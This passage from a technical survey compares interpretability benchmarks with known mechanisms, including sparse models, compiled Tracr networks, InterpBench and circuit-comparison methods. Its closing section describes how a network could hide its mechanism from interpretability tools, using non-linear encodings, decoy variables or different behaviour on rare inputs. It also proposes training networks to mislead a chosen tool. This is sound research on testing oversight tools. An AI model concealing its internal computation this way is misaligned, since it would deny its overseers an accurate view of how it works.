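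In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two language tasks. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model, and by a smaller margin.

Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights both shrinks the circuits and improves prediction, because each neuron then has fewer connections. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics cards are built to multiply dense matrices.

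### Circuits that the full model does not use

Pruning can find a small circuit that solves the task differently from the full model. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and pruned them for sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A model can get the right pronoun here by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the gender opposite to that of the second. These rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender, but the pruning data contained no such sentences.

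Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences, as the second rule would. The full model gave the correct pronoun 81%, so it must have been using something closer to the first rule.

In another test, the pruned model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this nonsense rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. A comment on Drori's post suggests that, with so many nodes to choose from, an optimiser can remove a set whose effects cancel in the way the task requires. The commenter recommends removing random subsets of the unused nodes, or subsets chosen to be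 unhelpful, instead of removing all of them. Anders and Garriga-Alonso had changed SIIT in a similar way, by swapping random combinations of unused parts.

These results do not directly refute OpenAI's circuits. Drori used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but Drori later suspected that they might be less faithful. Gao and colleagues also checked that deleting a circuit's nodes ruins the full model's performance on the task. But they concede that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with their values on other inputs and also swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. The successful prediction about long lists is better evidence for the bracket circuit than the circuit's size is.

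### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

Gao and colleagues want to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model next to an existing dense model, with a "bridge" before every attention layer and MLP that translates the activations of one into those of the other. One can then run the first few layers of the dense model, translate the result, and finish in the sparse model, or the other way round. Training keeps the output of these hybrids close to that of the dense model.

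In one experiment, Gao and colleagues gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to "single" and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A second experiment, meant to make the dense model treat `return True` like `while True`, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models and hand-picked signals. They show that the bridge finds directions that control the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model computes its answer with the same circuit, because changing activations along a direction can also affect the output through a normally dormant pathway, as Makelov and colleagues showed.

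*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that making a model sparse changes its mechanism. Draye and colleagues retrained existing models of up to 7 billion parameters to attend to far fewer tokens. The retrained GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention connections and predicted text almost as well as the original. But on two standard tasks, only 40% to 50% of its most important heads were also among the most important in the original. On ordinary text, 5% to 10% of its attention connections matched the strongest ones in the corresponding original head, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues regard this reorganisation as the purpose of the method, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain the original GPT-2.

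### Eight neurons at a time

The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues restricts activations rather than weights. It has five layers and 256 residual dimensions, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by a language model. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the $K$ most active ones fire at any position, and the others are set to zero. In the main model, $K$ is 8. The MLP computes

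$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big) = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of neurons that fire, $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is the direction in which it writes, called its value vector.

Korznikov and colleagues say this model provides an "operational ground truth" in two senses. The structural sense is that every MLP output is, by construction, a sum of eight known vectors from a known set of neurons. The semantic sense is that the neurons stand for things a person can recognise, which has to be tested.

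They used the structural ground truth to compare two tools that try to break activations down into a few meaningful directions. A sparse autoencoder receives the MLP's output and reconstructs it. A transcoder receives the MLP's input and predicts its output, so it has to imitate the computation. Both had 8,192 directions available, as many as there are neurons. The score takes each true value vector, finds the most similar direction $r_j$ that the tool learned, and averages over all $N$ neurons:

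$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(v_i, r_j).$$

| Version of the tools | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 8 directions active | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 4 directions active | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 16 directions active | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 8 active on average (BatchTopK) | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Nested dictionaries (Matryoshka) | 0.37 | 0.56 |

The transcoder does better in every comparison, even though it has to learn a mapping while the autoencoder only has to reproduce its input. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that imitating a computation constrains a tool more than reconstructing its result. Another, simpler reason may be that the transcoder receives the vector that determined which neurons fired, whereas the autoencoder has to infer which ones fired from their summed output.

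Neither tool recovers the neurons well. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and 0.46 to about 62 degrees. With this many directions in 256 dimensions, even a random dictionary would score about 0.24. The score is also lenient, because it lets several neurons match the same learned direction and doesn't penalize learned directions that match no neuron. Yet the autoencoder's reconstruction error was 3.8%, and the transcoder's was 1%. On an ordinary model, researchers would see only those low errors and could not tell how far the learned directions were from the real ones.

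The same model also provides superposition that comes from natural text. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs, which has eight times as many. Each new neuron mainly combined about 150 of the original ones. One new neuron responded to four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon". These mixtures are more realistic than those in a compressed Tracr model, and researchers can still compare them with the original neurons. But the small MLP learned only to copy a single layer, not to predict text.

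### Whether the known units mean anything

The output of any ordinary MLP is also a sum of known value vectors, one for each active neuron. But those neurons would make a poor answer key for a feature-finding tool, because most respond to many unrelated things. The Sparse Transformer's neurons are a better key only if the semantic claim about them is true.

To test it, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 100 randomly chosen neurons from the contexts that activated them most. The language model then used only each description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. It was right 87% of the time for the Sparse Transformer and 61% for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Guessing would give 50%. An ordinary model with equally wide MLPs reached 67%, so most of the gain comes from sparsity.

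The test favours strong activations, which were more likely to be among the examples. One neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". It also fires on words such as "that" and "in", at a tenth of its peak strength, so a description can be accurate for its strongest activations and still miss part of what the neuron does.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests single weights in weight-sparse models. Its pipeline sets one weight to zero, has a language model write a short rule for where this changes the predictions, and checks the rule on new text. About 15% of the nonzero MLP weights sampled from OpenAI's model had a reliable rule, compared with 10% in one of Drori's sparse models, 1.5% in a similar dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The rules can refer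 only to nearby tokens, so the true shares may be higher. Even a reliable rule only predicts when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight computes.

One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers in general, but separate rules for its nine incoming weights distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers. This suggests that a neuron is not always the most informative unit.

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, use fixed directions instead of learned ones. Before each MLP, their model has to rewrite the residual vector using a few directions from a large dictionary generated by a formula. These directions are arbitrary at first and acquire meanings during training. Most acquired two, because a direction's positive and negative values usually stood for unrelated concepts, and Mack and colleagues count each sign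 as a separate feature. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as for an ordinary model of similar ability. This overhead is low enough to make far larger models practical than with sparse weights.

The contrast with ordinary neurons may also be less sharp than it seems. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders.

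### Knowing the units without knowing the algorithm

With the Sparse Transformer, a researcher can check whether a tool has found the right value vectors and correctly identified which neurons fired. But there is no known correct answer for how the neurons work together. The weights specify the whole computation, as in any network, but there is no program or prescribed circuit that shows which steps lead to a given word.

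Korznikov and colleagues therefore search for circuits by experiment, as they would in an ordinary model. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", they found 11 neurons that reproduce 96% of the model's probability for "eat" when all the other neurons are off. They interpret the circuit as a hungry character looking for something to do, which leads to a verb about eating. Switching off only those 11 neurons cuts the probability to a fifth, so the model depends on them for this prompt.

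The results for "She brushed her hair and looked in the" are harder to interpret. Three neurons are enough to reproduce 96% of the probability of "mirror", but switching them off leaves 90% of it, so other neurons can evidently support the same prediction. If one tool returned those three neurons and another returned a different sufficient set, nothing in the model's design would show which was right, whereas for frac_prevs the compiled program would. The circuits also include only MLP neurons, while the attention heads that move information between words are ordinary ones.

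A tool can describe individual layers well and still get the algorithm wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines transcoders whose features can write to several later layers at once. In a small logical network with a known mechanism, these transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same answers. Comparing learned directions with the neurons of a single layer would not reveal this error. The researchers could detect it because they knew the network's intermediate steps as well as its units.

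## How far the known mechanism in each model can be trusted

Researchers know different things about the mechanisms in a compiled counter, a Transformer Program and a sparse language model, although they use the term "ground truth" for all three. The table separates what the construction determines from what training only encourages.

| Model | Fixed by construction | Only encouraged by training | How researchers checked it, and on which inputs | More realistic than a Tracr model in | Known failure |
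|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (Tracr) | Weights, variables, role of every part, program text | Nothing | The compiler works out the possible values of every variable for a finite vocabulary and length | – | Whether position codes belong to the circuit depends on the ablation |
| Compressed Tracr | Layer weights; one linear projection for all reading and writing | A match with the compiled model's answers and layer outputs | Accuracy and cosine similarity on the task's own inputs | Width of the stream, overlapping features | The sorting model encodes one variable differently |
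| InterpBench (SIIT) | Which head or MLP corresponds to which variable | That these parts behave like the variables and the others have no effect | Swaps between random task inputs, with 100% agreement in the 16 main models | Weights, behaviour under ACDC | frac_prevs loses all its accuracy when averages replace everything outside the circuit |
| Tracr-Injection | The list of variables and the layers that should encode them | That a linear map can read the variables and the answer depends on them | Decoding of one string, noise along the answer's directions, nine sets of unfamiliar inputs | A pretrained language model with its other abilities | Counting falls from 99.2% to 4.6% when z replaces y |
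| Transformer Programs | Program text that matches the discrete network exactly | Correct answers | Random test sets, a solver, and all 335,922 possible lists for one task | An algorithm learned from data | A program with a perfect test score answers six for seven equal values |
| Discrete Transformer | Which numbers each part reads | Correct answers | Errors of the fitted formulas on task data | A learned algorithm on ordinary numbers | Some formulas fit only the values in the data |
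| Decompiled transformers | Nothing about the mechanism | Correct answers | Agreement between program and network on at least 90% of inputs, up to 150 tokens long | Ordinary architecture and training | No program for 5 of the 14 formal-language models that generalised |
| Sparse language models | A limit on connections or active neurons | Good predictions of text or code | Pruned circuits on chosen prompts | Natural training data | A pruned circuit can answer differently from the full model |

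The second column determines which tools a model can test. InterpBench can test a tool that identifies the heads and MLPs in a circuit, because those are known, but not a tool that identifies how an MLP encodes its variable. Tracr-Injection provides labelled directions but doesn't specify which heads and MLPs are in the circuit.

The checks also cover very different ranges of input. Vergara-Browne and Soto require a fully injected algorithm to give correct answers on every kind of input, including kinds far from the training data. A compiled model meets this standard within its vocabulary and maximum length. A Transformer Program also meets it in a sense, because its code describes the discrete network on every input, including those the network gets wrong. InterpBench models have passed their tests only on inputs like those used in training.

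### Many circuits in one small network

So far the comparison has assumed that each network has a single mechanism, which an explanation either gets right or gets wrong. A hand-made example shows how that can fail. The function XOR returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Take a network with four hidden units,

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad d = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

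which computes $\tfrac12(a - 2b) + \tfrac12(c + d)$ and answers 1 if the result exceeds ¼.

| Inputs | $a - 2b$ | $c + d$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first half of this network computes "at least one, but not both", and the second computes "the first without the second, or the second without the first". If either half is deleted, the other still gives ½ or 0, so every answer stays correct. If a circuit only has to do the task on its own, this network therefore has two circuits with different algorithms.

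Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate by splitting its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. A neuron that computes $x_1 + x_2$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it can be read as "or" if the split is between 0 and 1, and as "and" if the split is between 1 and 2. The readings of later neurons have to be consistent with that choice, but each circuit still had about 536 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

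They also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm predicts. They tried two of the 56 logical formulas for XOR that fit into a network of this depth. Together, the two formulas matched the network perfectly in 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of alternative circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

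The task probably inflates these counts, because XOR has only four different inputs, apart from a little added noise, and so gives few chances to rule out an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly after four gates.

Being able to do the task alone is also a weak criterion for a circuit. In the four-unit example, if we run the network on the inputs 0, 0 but take $c$ from the inputs 1, 0, the result rises to ½ and the answer changes. So $a$ and $b$ cannot be the whole mechanism, and the full description includes both halves. Interchange interventions on the neurons an alignment includes are not enough either, because the 159 alignments had already passed them. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves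 out. SIIT's strictness loss trains for something close to this by penalising any effect from parts outside the circuit.

They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, because one extra neuron in a circuit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. Another option is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour. That may suit someone who wants to control a model, but it doesn't work for a benchmark, where only one answer counts as correct.

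### Mappings that can match any algorithm

Before an experimenter can swap a variable, they have to decide where in the network it is. The simplest choice is a set of neurons. A more flexible one is to rotate the activation vector first, swap some of the new coordinates, and rotate back. More generally, one can use any reversible function $\phi$ in place of the rotation:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\ \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big).$$

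*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that this freedom makes the test uninformative. Under fairly mild conditions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some $\phi$ makes the two agree on every interchange intervention. The inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are. Different inputs must lead to different activations at every layer, and each possible answer must be reachable from some activation at every layer. The network also needs enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

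The proof uses these conditions. Since an activation identifies the input, $\phi$ can calculate any variable the algorithm needs, whether or not the network does. After the swap, there is always an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and $\phi^{-1}$ can return it. $\phi$ can therefore do all of the algorithm's computation, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting.

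A mapping learned from data can come close to this in practice. The experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the task of working out which of two people receives something. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learn the task with training, yet a non-linear mapping reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

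Restricting the mapping to orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections) removes most of this freedom. For the largest model, linear mappings came close to perfect agreement only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear mapping can learn part of the task.

The non-linear mappings also had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that were not in the fitting data. The theorem guarantees only that mappings exist, and a particular mapping may be hard to learn. On a task that compares pairs of vectors, one of the candidate algorithms stayed near 50% accuracy with every mapping tested, probably because the non-linear network was too small.

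### What a mapping chosen in advance settles

The compiler and SIIT avoid most of this problem because the mapping is fixed in advance. In frac_prevs, Gupta and colleagues assigned `is_x` to the entire output of the first MLP before training. They did not later fit a function that could do the calculation in place of the network. If the network matches the program under swaps, the match must come from the network's weights.

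In Tracr-Injection, Vergara-Browne and Soto learn the matrix that reads the variables while they train GPT-2. This leaves more freedom than SIIT, but far less than a non-linear mapping would, because the mapping is linear and each of its outputs has a label from the start.

A fixed mapping can show that the stated description fits, but it can't rule out others. Swapping the output of an entire MLP gives the same result whether the MLP writes a position as a one-hot code or as a number, and many different arrangements of neurons inside it could compute the same variable. The InterpBench circuits are closer to unique at the level of whole heads and MLPs. A rival circuit that omitted a component that matters would fail to predict the effect of some swap, and one that added an outside component would predict an effect that hardly ever occurs. This argument covers only single swaps on inputs from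 the task, and it fails for the few circuit components that turned out to have no effect.

### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

Sun and Toneva ask only whether two networks share an interpretation, without determining which interpretation is correct. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements the first also implements the second. Interpretations depend on a chosen level of detail, because a definition that omits it leads to absurd results.

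Equivalence is estimated by altering components of each network that do not affect its behaviour, which produces a variant with the same mechanism. Each network's activations are then compared with those of its own variant and those of the other network to see which are closer. The score is 1 if the variant is closer half the time and 0 if it is always closer.

Sun and Toneva's 600 networks for recognising permutations follow six programs, four that sort the list and two that count. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between a sorting program and a counting program. Two mechanisms can therefore be partly alike, and Sun and Toneva suggest treating the score as a matter of degree. On the task with two names, models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.13 against each other, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had also found different circuits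 in the two families.

The method still depends on known mechanisms in two ways. The experiment with permutations is a fair calibration only if SIIT-style training made each network follow its program. Producing variants of a language model also requires already knowing which components lie outside the circuit.

Comparing the circuits themselves is less reliable than it looks. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, including a dense model and one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each of these two, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.67, about what two lists of ten would give if they shared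 eight heads.

But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by head number, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028, about one shared head in every two comparisons. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected by chance.

Sheng and Fu got a firmer result by intervening on the sparse model. They removed the components that belonged to the circuit for a proof with several rules but not to the circuits for the single rules. Accuracy on the five kinds of longer proof fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

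A benchmark with a known mechanism can compare an extracted circuit with that mechanism instead of with another extracted circuit. Its scores still depend on what it counts as one component and which ablation it uses to define an effect, as the two ablations of compiled models showed.

### From constructed models to natural ones

People who test a tool on a constructed model usually want to know how it would perform on a natural one. Their reasoning runs as follows:

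1. The constructed model uses the stated mechanism.
2. It resembles natural models in the respects on which the tool's performance depends.
3. So the tool will succeed or fail on natural models as it did here.

The first premise is certain for a compiled model and well supported for single swaps in an InterpBench model, but it is false for at least one variable in the compressed sorting model. When the premise is false, a tool can score lower for giving a correct answer.

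The second premise can hold for one tool and fail for another. Gupta and colleagues support it by showing a histogram of weights and how accuracy changes as ACDC discards connections. This evidence is relevant to ACDC but not to tools that use gradients, and the gradients in these models turned out to be unusually small.

The premise is also stronger than either conclusion requires. For a tool's success to carry over to natural models, the constructed model need only be no easier for the tool than they are, and for a failure to carry over, it need only be no harder.

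A method's success on constructed models is weaker evidence of how it will do on ordinary models than its failure is, because constructed models are small and do a single task. For example, of the circuit explainers that Khan and colleagues tested, the one that gave the best descriptions on InterpBench did worst on a circuit from Llama-3-8B.

Both groups of benchmark builders therefore give more weight to a method's failures than to its successes. Lindner and colleagues call a test on compiled models "a minimum bar". Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench "a worst-case analysis" and write that methods which cannot find accurate circuits there will not give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models. (The term "worst-case" is confusing, because a small network with one task should be close to the best case for a tool.) Both claims hold only if the constructed model is no harder to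 analyze than a natural one. Only Lindner and colleagues allow for exceptions.

There are exceptions even for simple tools, such as edge attribution patching (EAP), which relies on gradients. When a compiled head selects a single token, that token outweighs bos by a factor of $e^{50}$, so the softmax is almost perfectly flat, with a slope of about $e^{-50}$, or $2 \times 10^{-22}$. EAP would therefore give practically no credit to the inputs that decide where the head attends, even when swapping those inputs would change the answer. Tracr's factor of 100 causes this problem, which trained heads do not generally have.

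Plain EAP may have done poorly on InterpBench for a similar reason, because training left very small gradients in the benchmark's models. If so, those results don't show how well it would work on language models. Exact patching scored below chance on the SIIT model that Mueller and colleagues trained. If researchers applied the worst-case rule literally, they would have to give up exact patching for language models because of that one constructed network.

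A tool's failure on a constructed model is informative if its cause is also present in natural models, so researchers need to find the cause. On InterpBench, integrated gradients gives better results, which suggests that the problem lies in the local gradients rather than the circuits. The next step would be to measure gradients in an ordinarily trained network of the same size on the same task. Testing a tool on models built by several methods also helps, because a compiled model, an SIIT model and a Transformer Program are unlikely to share an artefact.

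### Mechanisms that a network hides

None of the projects in the table trained a network to hide its mechanism. SIIT's losses reward correct answers, agreement with the circuit under swaps, and no effects outside it. The algorithm loss in Tracr-Injection even rewards GPT-2 for making its variables easy to read. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream as a disguise, but this would hide the mechanism only from someone who reads the raw coordinates.

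The benchmarks therefore do not measure how well a tool would perform on a network whose training had worked against it. Such a network could encode a variable non-linearly, where linear tools could not find it. More powerful mappings would not be a simple fix, since Sutter and colleagues showed that they can find an algorithm the network does not use. The network could also contain decoy variables that are easy to decode but do not affect the answer, or use a different method on rare inputs missing from the test data.

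Some constructed models have these properties by accident. The compressed sorting model changed an encoding, and one histogram program failed only on inputs that random tests almost never include. But their training did not select for errors that a particular tool would miss.

Researchers could test this by adding a fourth loss to SIIT that rewards the network whenever a chosen tool returns the wrong circuit, while the other losses keep the network following the right one. The correct circuit would still be known, so they could measure how much accuracy the tool loses. Plain EAP, a gradient-based tool, did poorly on InterpBench even though the networks passed every swap and nobody had trained them to mislead it, which suggests that such training could succeed.
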